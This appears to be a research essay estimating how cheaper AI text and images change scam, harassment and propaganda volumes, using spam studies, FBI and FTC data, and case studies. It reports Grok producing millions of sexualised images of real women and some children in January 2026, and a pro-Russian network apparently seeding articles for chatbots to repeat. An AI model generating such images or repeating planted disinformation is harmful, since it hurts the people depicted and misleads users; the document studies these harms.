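The available figures count four different things: attempts that security companies detect, scams that people notice, complaints from victims, and money lost. The gaps between them are huge. Microsoft (2026) counted about 10.7 million cases of business email compromise, in which an email impersonates a boss or supplier to get money out of an employee, in the first quarter of 2026. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this kind to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, or about 6,200 a quarter. That is about one complaint for every 1,700 attempts, although the two counts cover different periods and countries.

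### The share of spam that AI writes

The best evidence that spammers use language models comes from a study by Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. The 2025 Internet Measurement Conference accepted the study, and *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) calls it the first academic work to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing.

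The researchers analyzed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether a model wrote a particular email, so they measured how often three AI detectors were wrong. They estimated the false alarm rate using emails sent before ChatGPT came out, which people almost certainly wrote, and also tested the detectors on AI emails they had generated themselves. Based on the most precise detector, models wrote at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the business email compromise messages in April 2025.

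The AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the human ones, but sounded no more urgent, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Some of the AI emails were reworded copies of a single message, which Barracuda thinks the senders used to test which wording got past filters and drew clicks.

The AI share of spam can rise without any increase in volume. A spammer who sends a million emails a month and has a model reword half of them reaches an AI share of 50 percent without sending any more email. Barracuda reports shares but not totals, so we can't tell from its figures whether AI-written emails replaced others or added to the total.

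AI's share of spam limits how much AI can have increased the total, provided that AI didn't also lead people to send more human-written spam. Without AI, spammers would then have sent at least as many emails as people still write. In April 2025, that was 49 of every 100 spam emails, so AI can have multiplied spam by at most 100/49, or 2.04. For business email compromise, the limit was 100/86, or 1.16. Both figures rest on cautious estimates of the AI share. The limit rises quickly as the share grows, and would be 10 if models wrote 90 percent of spam.

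Cheaper writing alone probably didn't push spam close to its ceiling. Writing is about 5 percent of the cost of bulk spam, so even if it became free, spam volume would double only with an elasticity of about 14. But spammers who use AI to polish their emails are trying to make each one more likely to succeed. If better wording doubled that probability, an elasticity of 1 would be enough to double the volume.

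### Counts of phishing sites and scams

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing sites, the fake web pages that phishing messages link to. Its latest totals are in the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). APWG's 2025 announcement covers the first half of 2025 and looks back to 2023. *ALHD* (2025), a paper about detecting AI-written Arabic, quotes a figure for 2024.

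| Quarter | Phishing sites |
|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 1.28 million |
| Q3 2024 | 932,923 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,003,924 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 |

The latest quarterly total is 16 percent lower than in the second quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was about half a year old. Annual totals barely changed between 2024 and 2025, going from 3.76 million to 3.8 million, according to APWG's review of 2025. Volume may be picking up now, as June 2026 was the busiest month since April 2023.

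Thousands of different links can lead to one site, and any number of emails can carry them, so the site count would miss even a huge increase in messages that led to the same sites. APWG also counts email campaigns, which it distinguishes by subject line. AI ought to inflate this number, because a model can give every copy of an email a different subject. But the count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951. Some of these swings may come from changes in reporting, since mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to APWG.

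The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counted 1,298,579 phishing attacks from August to October 2025, 1,206,064 in the following three months, and 1,028,332 from February to April 2026, a fall of 21 percent in half a year. But APWG's count rose by 9 percent over nearly the same period, from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

The most striking increase comes from the internet company Akamai, which recorded about 3.2 million online scams from July to September 2025 and 6.4 million from April to June 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*). The data come from Akamai's partner Bolster AI. The count includes fake shops, bogus job offers and spoofed event sites (Akamai, 2026, *AI-Driven Digital Deception Is Escalating Enterprise Fraud and Shrinking Phishing Lifespans*). Akamai counts phishing separately, and its phishing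 detections rose by 61 percent. APWG's phishing count rose by 20 percent between the same two quarters, so the measured growth depends heavily on the data source.

Akamai's figures also include a reason to doubt that a doubling of detections means twice as much scamming. The average phishing attack lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to Akamai's *State of the Internet Report*. A phisher whose sites disappear twice as fast has to set up twice as many to keep the same number online. The number online at any moment is the number of new sites per day times the days each one lasts:

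1.61 × 22/48.3 = 0.73

If phishing attacks also lasted about 48 days in the third quarter of 2025, when the count begins, the number of phishing sites online at once would have fallen by about 27 percent even though detections rose by 61 percent. If the lifespan of scam sites shrank by the same proportion, the number online at once would have fallen by 9 percent while detections doubled.

AI makes new sites cheaper to build, but it also helps security teams find and remove old ones, so more new sites could be a response to faster removal as well as to lower costs. The timing fits cheaper website building better than cheaper text, because Akamai's comparison starts almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when writing already cost next to nothing.

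Attempts at business email compromise have risen even faster. The number asking for a wire transfer, which the security company Fortra tracks, rose by 136 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*. It fell by 25 percent in the next quarter (APWG, 2026) and rose by 88 percent in the one after that, which made it 3.3 times as high as nine months earlier. But a single gang, Scripted Sparrow, drove much of the latest rise. It sends fake invoices for executive coaching and controls a vast network of mule accounts. The total is therefore weak evidence of how misusers in general respond to cost.

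### How often people see scams

In January 2026, the Finnish security company F-Secure surveyed 10,000 people in ten countries. Its *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* found that 56 percent encountered scam attempts at least monthly, the same share as a year earlier.

The share of people who see scams at least monthly would probably rise if scams became more common, although someone who went from one scam a week to ten would give the same answer. In the survey, 36 percent of respondents saw scams at least weekly, 56 percent at least monthly, and 84 percent at least once in the past year. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that fits the weekly and monthly figures also predicts the yearly one almost exactly. On that curve, doubling everyone's scams would raise the monthly share from 56 to about 65 percent, and a 25 percent increase would raise it by three percentage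 points.

The survey would therefore probably have picked up a large general increase. It could still have missed growth concentrated among people who already got scams every day, or scams so well written that nobody noticed them. It also covers only one year, and spammers were already using AI widely when that year began.

By contrast, 52 percent of people who had fallen for a scam said in the 2026 survey that they lost money, up from 22 percent in 2025. Such a large jump in one year is somewhat suspect. The consequences that victims reported in 2026 add up to 99 percent, so each person apparently picked just one. If the 2025 survey asked the question differently, that could explain part of the rise.

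The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received about five million complaints about unwanted phone calls in fiscal year 2021 and 48 percent fewer in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Most people who complained lost nothing, so the complaints are a better measure of exposure than of fraud. Complaints may also have fallen because people got tired of reporting calls.

### Complaints and losses

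The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Losses were 26 percent higher than in 2024 and about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. The totals combine crimes with very different trends, as this comparison of 2023 with 2025 shows.

| Type of crime | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Change in complaints | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
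| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | −36% | +1,052% |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | +15% | +3% |
| Tech and customer support | 37,560 | 47,794 | +27% | +131% |
| Confidence and romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | +30% | +42% |
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | +84% | +89% |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | +128% | +102% |

Phishing complaints fell by more than a third while losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127, which a few very large thefts could have caused. The rise in losses doesn't support the idea that easier phishing lowers total theft, but it isn't evidence of more phishing either.

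The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million the year before. Reported losses again grew faster than the number of reports, rising from just over $12 billion to $15.9 billion. Adding the FTC's figures to the FBI's may count some victims twice.

For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, about 2 percent of the total, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land notes that the FBI had not reported these figures separately before, so they can't show a trend. They probably also miss most of the AI that scammers use. A victim may suspect a cloned voice but has little reason to notice that a model corrected the grammar in an email. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI itself says the numbers may be too low. Hao and colleagues' figure of 51 percent of spam is far higher, which suggests that victims' reports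 are a poor way to measure AI use.

### Why the figures disagree

Better filters could hide an increase in sending. If spammers sent twice as many emails but half the usual share got through, people would see no more scams than before, which is what F-Secure found. Filters affect APWG's flat count of phishing sites less directly, because a site exists whether or not the emails linking to it arrive. But they can lower that count by keeping the emails from people who would have reported them. None of these figures is based on the number of emails sent, so we can't use them to work out how much of an increase filters are hiding.

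There is better evidence that scammers have moved from email to other channels. APWG (2025) reports that email phishing campaigns were falling in the third quarter of 2025 while criminals turned to text messages and QR codes. Phishing by text message then rose 40 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that in the FTC's data for 2025, scammers most often made contact by text message, while the largest losses began on social media.

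A study of email alone could badly underestimate the response to cheaper text. In F-Secure's survey, email was the main scam channel for 53 percent of people. Assuming those shares also describe the number of attempts, if email scams stayed level and scams on other channels doubled, total volume would rise by 47 percent, but an email company would measure an elasticity of zero. However, F-Secure asked about scams in general and still found no increase, so over that year scams on other channels seem mostly to have replaced email scams rather than added to them.

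Larger thefts explain most of the growth in losses. The FBI received 791,790 complaints in 2020, with losses of $4.2 billion, or about $5,300 per complaint. By 2025, complaints had risen by only 27 percent, but the average loss had nearly quadrupled to $20,699. An FTC official attributed part of the rise in the FTC's figures to a sharp increase in people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

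Cheaper attempts alone should lower the average loss, because the added targets have less to lose. The average loss reported to the FBI rose instead, which suggests that scammers got better at taking large sums or switched to scams that bring in more. Investment scams, for instance, cost complainants an average of about $118,500 each in 2025 and made up 41 percent of all losses. People who lose small amounts may also be less likely to complain to the FBI, so its figures would leave out some of the poorer victims.

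Changes in reporting probably explain some of the sudden movements. Phishing complaints to the FBI dropped by 35 percent between 2023 and 2024, then by only 1 percent the next year. A gradual change in criminals' costs wouldn't produce this pattern. But APWG's average quarterly figure for 2024 was about 27 percent below its figure for the second quarter of 2023. Since APWG collects its reports separately from the FBI, some of the fall in phishing was probably real.

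The phishing data can't support the remaining explanation, that misusers don't respond much to cost, because cheaper text barely changed the cost of bulk phishing. Even with an elasticity of 2, free text would raise volume by only 11 percent. APWG's total changed by 4 to 21 percent from one quarter to the next in 2025 and early 2026, so an 11 percent rise would not stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

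### What elasticities the figures allow

The next table shows the elasticity each series would imply if nothing but the cost had changed. One column assumes AI cut the cost per attempt by 5 percent, as in bulk spam. The other assumes 44 percent, the earlier estimate for a scam in which low-paid writing makes up half the cost and becomes eight times cheaper.

| Series | Change | ε if cost fell 5% | ε if cost fell 44% |
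|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites (APWG), Q2 2023 to Q2 2026 | × 0.84 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Phishing detections (Muncaster), Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | × 1.61 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Scam detections (Muncaster), Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | × 2.0 | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| People who see scams monthly (F-Secure), 2025 to 2026 | × 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud reports (FTC), 2024 to 2025 | × 1.15 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Romance scam complaints (FBI), 2023 to 2025 | × 1.30 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
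| Investment scam complaints (FBI), 2023 to 2025 | × 1.84 | 11.9 | 1.1 |

A negative number means something else reduced the count by more than cheaper text could have increased it. Losses aren't in the table because they also depend on how much each victim loses.

Other causes can greatly change the numbers in the 5 percent column. Every number there falls by 13.5 if those causes alone would have doubled volume, and rises by 13.5 if they would have halved it. So these series don't narrow the range of ε for bulk phishing and spam. The postal estimates are a better guide, even though they describe a different and legal business.

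In the 44 percent column, the same doubling or halving changes the numbers by only 1.2. This makes the figures for investment and romance scams more useful, since conversation is a large part of their cost. These scams did grow early on. Lu and Butler studied scam texts posted on Reddit and found that messages that try to get a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. They can't say how many of these a model wrote, and they point out that cheap phishing kits were spreading at the same time.

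The implied elasticity for investment scams depends heavily on how much AI has cut costs. If ChatGPT lets a worker handle twice as many victims, the cost per attempt falls by a quarter, and the 84 percent rise in complaints implies an elasticity of 2.1, compared with 1.1 if the cost falls by 44 percent. But complaints count successful scams, so they also rise when a larger share of attempts succeed. If AI also raised the success probability by 25 percent, that would explain part of the increase directly and part by making more attempts worthwhile. The elasticity would then be about 0.8 if the cost fell by a quarter and 0.5 if it fell by 44 percent.

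All four numbers assume that AI caused the whole rise, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. Complaints about investment scams could have risen anyway, because scam compounds expanded and more people now own cryptocurrency. Complaints about government impersonation rose even more, by 128 percent. The FTC saw a 40 percent rise in such reports in 2025 and links it partly to the fake road-toll texts, which need only a kit and a short template. Cheaper writing can explain very little of that growth, which suggests that other causes can produce large rises.

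## Harassment and propaganda, where the sender is not after money

A fraudster can compare what an attempt is likely to earn with what it costs, so the break-even rule fits fraud fairly well. It fits badly when a teenager makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, because the reward is satisfaction, a laugh from friends or standing in an online group rather than money. For a state that pays for propaganda, the reward is a political effect that nobody can measure reliably. The obstacles differ too. Ten years ago, making an abusive picture took an evening and some skill with photo-editing software, or the embarrassment of asking someone else to make it.

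One way to adapt the rule is to say that a person makes an attempt when

b > m + e

Here b is the satisfaction the person expects, m is the money the attempt costs, and e covers effort, skill, shame and the fear of getting caught. To make them comparable, b and e are expressed as the sums of money the person would consider equivalent. Suppose m is 10 cents and e is $10. Making the tool free lowers m + e by 1 percent. Replacing the evening of photo editing with one typed sentence might cut e to 50 cents, which lowers m + e by 94 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the free tool would raise the number of attempts by half a percent, while the typed sentence would roughly quadruple it.

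By the same reasoning, having to install a program or create an account may deter more people than a small charge. AI also removes a larger share of the cost here than for bulk spam. Writing is about 5 percent of the cost of a spam email, but making the picture is nearly all the cost of an abusive image, since posting it is free.

### Who makes the additional attempts

Someone with a grudge against one woman may lose interest after a few pictures, however cheap the next one is, whereas a fraudster who has earned $50 from one victim wants the next $50 just as much. This is the best argument for expecting harassment to have a low elasticity, but it applies only to the number of attempts each person makes. Lower prices could still increase the number of people who harass someone.

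Suppose 1,000 people would spend an hour making a fake image of somebody they know, and 50,000 would spend a minute. If a new tool cuts the time from an hour to a minute, the number of participants rises fiftyfold, mostly through people who would never have used a photo editor. The elasticity is then about 0.96, even if everybody stops after two images.

There is some evidence of such unmet demand. On the anonymous forum 4chan, people post photos of women and ask other users to "nudify" them, meaning to make fake images of the women undressed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 16,876 of these requests and found that 22.6 percent got an answer, which leaves about 13,000 unanswered. If every requester had used a free tool instead, there would have been 4.4 times as many images with no new requests. Three quarters of the requests were for pictures of people who were not celebrities,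 so probably no one else would have made those images. The multiple could be too high, because some requesters may have got the images elsewhere, or too low, because it leaves out people who were too embarrassed to ask.

Demand also seems to persist when a supplier shuts down. In spring 2025, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, shut down, and the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares posts on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other series chosen to track the board's earlier activity. Posts had been below the control and then rose above it. The p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence, though it was the lowest the test could give with ten series in the comparison.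 4chan had been offline for eleven days just before, which makes the timing harder to interpret.

### Harm that needs no attention from the victim

Congestion protects people from spam because an unopened message does no damage beyond taking up space. But a sexualised fake can hurt a woman even if she never sees it, because her classmates or employer may see it, or because she may suffer from knowing that it exists. People's limited reading time therefore doesn't limit how many women strangers can target with these fakes in a day.

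For abusive messages sent to one person, harm may rise faster than volume. Most people can ignore one insult, but several hundred in a night can drive someone off a platform. If harm grew as the number of messages to the power 1.5, four times as many messages would do eight times the harm. Harm could also rise more slowly than volume, with a power below 1. A woman who has already had a thousand insults may hardly notice the next hundred, and the first fake nude to circulate in a school probably does more damage than the fifth. No study measures the relationship well enough to show whether the power is above or below 1.

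The shape of the curve matters less if the added attempts target new people, because total harm then rises roughly in line with the number of victims.

Saturation can still weaken the motive. Someone who posts a fake to impress an audience gets less of a reaction when the audience has already seen thousands like it, so some harassment should fade as the novelty wears off. But this offers no protection against someone who wants to hurt a particular person.

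### Grok in January 2026

The largest known burst of this kind of abuse took place on the social network X, whose owner, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Users could reply to anyone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture in a public reply. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

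Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Its output peaked at nearly 600,000 images a day. Conger et al. analysed 525,000 of the images with AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

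The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a broader definition that also included men and children. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and extrapolated that about 3 million of all 4.6 million images were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put that total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

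Two other counts cover shorter periods. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Guardian counted up to 6,000 requests, rather than images, an hour for bikini pictures, according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026). The table converts all four counts to hourly rates.

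| Count | Period | What it includes | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 11,400 |
| Oh | One day in early January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 |
| The Guardian | Busiest hours, first week of January | Requests for bikini pictures | Up to 6,000 |

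The counts agree well, given their different definitions. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected a separate sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of them. Of those images, 81 percent showed women, or 43 percent of the whole sample, which is close to the 41 percent that Conger and colleagues found.

A change in price did not cause the fourteenfold surge, because asking Grok for a picture on X was free both in the nine days before 31 December and in the nine days after. But millions of people learned that they could do it, and saw others doing it openly under their own account names. In terms of the adapted rule, shame fell, and it probably fell further with each picture that went up without consequences. The reward may also have risen, since the pictures had an audience.

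Ease of use probably explains much of the gap between Grok and the specialised undressing sites. The five other leading sites produced an average of 79 such images an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, so Oh's figure for Grok is about 85 times as high. X put the victim's photo, the tool and the audience in one place. In Bouchaud's sample of posts mentioning Grok, 95 percent were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found similar or repeated wording in half the requests in a one-hour sample from 7 January. Users were copying prompts from one another, so they didn't have to write their own.

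### What the paywall did

Overnight from 8 to 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. Nolan gives the price as $8 a month. But CNN (2026) reported that anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's own website and app still made images for free. The button still worked for free users on 15 January, when Matthews (2026) tested it for the Washington Times.

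Conger and colleagues write that the limit significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users, who mostly pay for their accounts, made 22 percent of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have dropped by 78 percent. The share after the restriction can't be used to estimate the actual drop, because it would be close to 100 percent however many people had paid to continue.

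The only figure for harmful images after the paywall is unconfirmed. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, a news summary, credits Oh with an estimate of roughly 1,500 an hour but doesn't name the original report. That would be 22 percent of the earlier 6,700, almost exactly what the simple calculation gives. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't confirm an estimate that can't be traced to its source. The charity Refuge expected the paywall to reduce volume only "marginally", which looks too pessimistic for requests to Grok's public account.

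Even if the 78 percent fall were confirmed, calculating an elasticity would require a value for the user's time, because the price started at zero, as it did in the email postage experiments. Suppose typing a request and waiting for the picture takes a minute, worth 33 cents. An $8 monthly subscription raises the cost per image to $4.33 for someone who makes two images a month, so a 78 percent fall implies an elasticity of about 0.6. For someone who makes 100 images a month, the cost rises only to 41 cents, and the same fall implies an elasticity of 7.

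The mix of light and heavy users is unclear. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each, but the sample missed many images, so the true average is higher. CIR found that a group of prolific accounts made a substantial share of the requests.

CIR points out that the billing details required for a subscription also make users easier to identify and make it harder for a banned user to come back under a new name. Some of those who stopped may have been willing to pay $8 but unwilling to attach a bank card to a request to undress a stranger. The paywall raised m and e together, and their effects can't be separated with this data.

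X then began to refuse the requests. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). Refusals seem to have started before the announcement. The detection company Copyleaks, quoted by CP24 (2026), found that Grok was answering fewer image requests, even from premium users, and sometimes toning the pictures down. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January.

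The refusals probably account for most of the fall in the share of images that were revealing, because a paywall alone shouldn't have changed that share much unless subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else. The paywall accounts for part of the fall in the total number of images. If that total fell to 22 percent of its earlier level and the revealing share fell from 50 to 10 percent, the number of revealing images would have fallen to about 4 percent of its earlier level.

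These figures cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on an analysis of Grok content from mid-January, the overwhelming majority of which showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics describes 2,000 user conversations with that pattern and found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Nobody has published a count of private images before and after the paywall, so we can't tell how many users moved from X to the app. Even if many did, the change would have spared some victims, because a harasser who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers gets much less out of a private picture.

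### What a propagandist does with the savings

State propaganda differs from both fraud and harassment in that the person who pays for it is usually not the person who writes it. A government may give an operation a fixed budget, so that cheaper content means more content. Or it may ask for a certain number of posts a day, and then the operation can produce the same amount for less money.

Musser's 2023 cost analysis describes the savings as they looked in the first months after ChatGPT's release. A model could save money even if people checked every draft, as long as about one in four was usable. Musser also found that an AI company's monitoring of its users would add little to propagandists' costs while free alternatives existed. Models have since improved so much that the one-in-four threshold is mainly of historical interest, and an operator who skips the checking can save far more than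 the two thirds in Musser's analysis.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, in *Generative Propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets with light edits. It then started using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. After that, its daily output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive to American readers as the earlier ones.

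In the harm formula, the efficacy uplift was about 1 and the volume uplift was above 2. Anyone who tested only persuasiveness would have concluded that AI made no difference to this operation.

The elasticity depends on how much the model saved, which the study doesn't report. If it halved the cost of an article, a doubling of output implies an elasticity of 1. If it cut the cost to a tenth, the elasticity is 0.3. The study also covers a single site with no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the site's owners had planned to expand anyway. Not all the articles were attempts to persuade, either. DCWeekly's best-known story was a false report that Ukraine's president had bought two luxury yachts, but much of the rest was filler to make the site look like a real newspaper. More filler may make a planted story more believable without a matching increase in the number of planted stories.

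### Whether demand limits misinformation

More articles need not mean more readers. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, and that a greater quantity of misinformation would matter little because demand is limited. False stories were already abundant and free before ChatGPT, but most people see few of them. Most of what gets read is read by a small group with strong partisan views or low trust in institutions, who already have more false stories than they can use. The paper makes similar points about quality and personalisation, arguing that propagandists could already produce convincing fakes with older tools but mostly didn't bother.

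The argument is about how many people see false stories, so it is compatible with a high volume elasticity. It depends on how people choose what to read. Simon and colleagues in effect deny that people choose at random. Readers go to outlets they know, so a new site with ten thousand articles starts with no audience. In the inbox model, by contrast, a recipient opens messages at random, so if false stories made up 1 percent of the supply, their readership would grow almost in proportion to their number.

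Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half the cases, which included campaign material and satire. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Some exposure, however, doesn't depend on demand. People who posted holiday photos on X in January hadn't asked for altered versions of them. Replies under a popular post, comments on a local news page and messages in a family chat group reach people who weren't looking for them. Demand also limits propaganda less where it used to be in short supply, for example in a language with few speakers or a town election that no propagandist would previously have paid a writer to cover.

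Another reply is that propaganda can reach people through chatbots even if few people visit the sites that publish it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, publishes millions of articles a year but has hardly any visitors. Some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for the software that collects text for chatbots. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of its tests. If that held generally, human demand would set no limit, since chatbots would pass the claims on to people who had asked ordinary questions. But Alyukov and colleagues found much less of this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their tests, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on obscure topics that reliable outlets hadn't covered. NewsGuard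 asked about claims that the network was known to promote, so the lower figures are probably closer to what ordinary users see.

### Small obstacles

Since effort may matter more than money here, experiments with small obstacles are more informative than experiments with prices. WhatsApp has run the largest ones. It limited forwarding to five chats at a time, first in India in 2018 and then worldwide in 2019. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people. The company reported that the number of such messages fell by 70 percent.

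A user could still reach five chats by forwarding a message five times, so the limit added only a few seconds. But the 70 percent figure overstates how strongly each person responded, because forwarding compounds. If everyone in a chain passes on 20 percent fewer copies, there are 67 percent fewer copies in circulation after five steps. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the earlier limit of five, using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed the spread of messages considerably, but the most contagious ones still reached most of the network.

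A prompt is an even smaller obstacle. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked some users to think again before posting something its software judged offensive. Users cancelled 9 percent of these posts and revised 22 percent. Over the whole experiment, prompted users posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than the control group. That is a sizeable fall for one extra tap, though the prompt also reminds users that other people will read the post. Users sent most of the tweets unchanged, which suggests that obstacles of this size mainly stop people who didn't care much about posting.

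Obstacles deter legitimate users as well. Hill and Shaw (2021), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly made contributors log in before editing. The rule stopped a large part of the vandalism and other poor edits, but most of the edits it prevented were good ones, even though creating an account is free and takes only a minute or two. The Grok paywall also affected legitimate users. Nearly half the images in Bouchaud's sample did not show anyone in minimal attire, and the people who made those had to pay $8 too.

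## How the elasticity could be estimated

The growth in misuse volume since 2022 is not enough on its own to estimate ε, because message quality, filters, phishing kits and victims' reporting habits all changed along with the cost.

Write φ for the share of attempts that a count captures, and g for the growth, in logarithms, that misuse would have had at an unchanged cost. An observed count O then changes by

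ln(O1/O0) = ε × ln(C0/C1) + g + ln(φ1/φ0)

Dividing the left side by ln(C0/C1) gives ε only if the last two terms add up to zero. If cost halves and ε is 0.5, attempts rise by 41 percent. But if a better filter also cuts the share of attempts that get through by 30 percent, delivered mail falls by 1 percent and the estimate of ε is about zero.

| What changed | Error in an ε taken from the trend |
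|---|---|
| Messages work better | Too high, since better messages also bring more attempts |
| Kits and other tools got cheaper, but the analyst counts only AI's saving | Too high |
| Filters improved, and the count covers delivered messages | Too low |
| Filters improved, and the count covers detected messages | Too high |
| Victims report more often | Too high |
| Victims tire of reporting | Too low |
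| AI cut costs by less than the analyst assumes | Too low |

Comparing two kinds of misuse removes any distortion that affects both equally. Lu and Butler counted 98,584 scam conversations posted on Reddit in 2025, the most in any year, and note that either more scams or more reporting could explain the rise. From 2020 to 2025, scams that need a reply grew by 100 percent a year, and scams that need only a click grew by 57 percent. Overall growth in posting cancels out of the ratio between the two, which rose about 27 percent a year. A fall in the cost of conversation would push the ratio in this direction. But more than two of those years came before ChatGPT, and press coverage of reply-based scams was also growing, which may have prompted more people to post about them.

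Even a careful comparison can mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. Estimates of how much ChatGPT reduced the number of questions people ask each other online range from zero to 25 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give factual advice with 90 hobby communities over the same months, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, treating each as if it were ChatGPT's launch date. These false launch dates produced "effects" as large as the published ones. Misuse researchers with enough old data could run the same check.

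### Outages, price cuts and new models

A sudden loss of access is easier to learn from than gradual adoption, as *Beyond Code* (2025) argues, because early adopters may differ from other people in skill and motivation. ChatGPT's outages cut off access suddenly, and OpenAI publishes their times. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses the outages to estimate how relying on the model affects students' learning. Singapore Management University reports that stock trading fell by roughly 10 percent during outages.

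A mail provider could compare scam volume during an outage with the same hours in other weeks. Live conversations would be more informative than bulk email, because a spammer can write templates in advance but a scam worker needs the next reply now. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes automated decoys that pose as victims and keep scammers talking. In one chat, the scammer apparently pasted in a request meant for a language model, asking it to improve a sentence. Researchers could check whether scammers write to such decoys less often when ChatGPT is down. (The decoys would have to run on another company's model, or they would fall silent too.)

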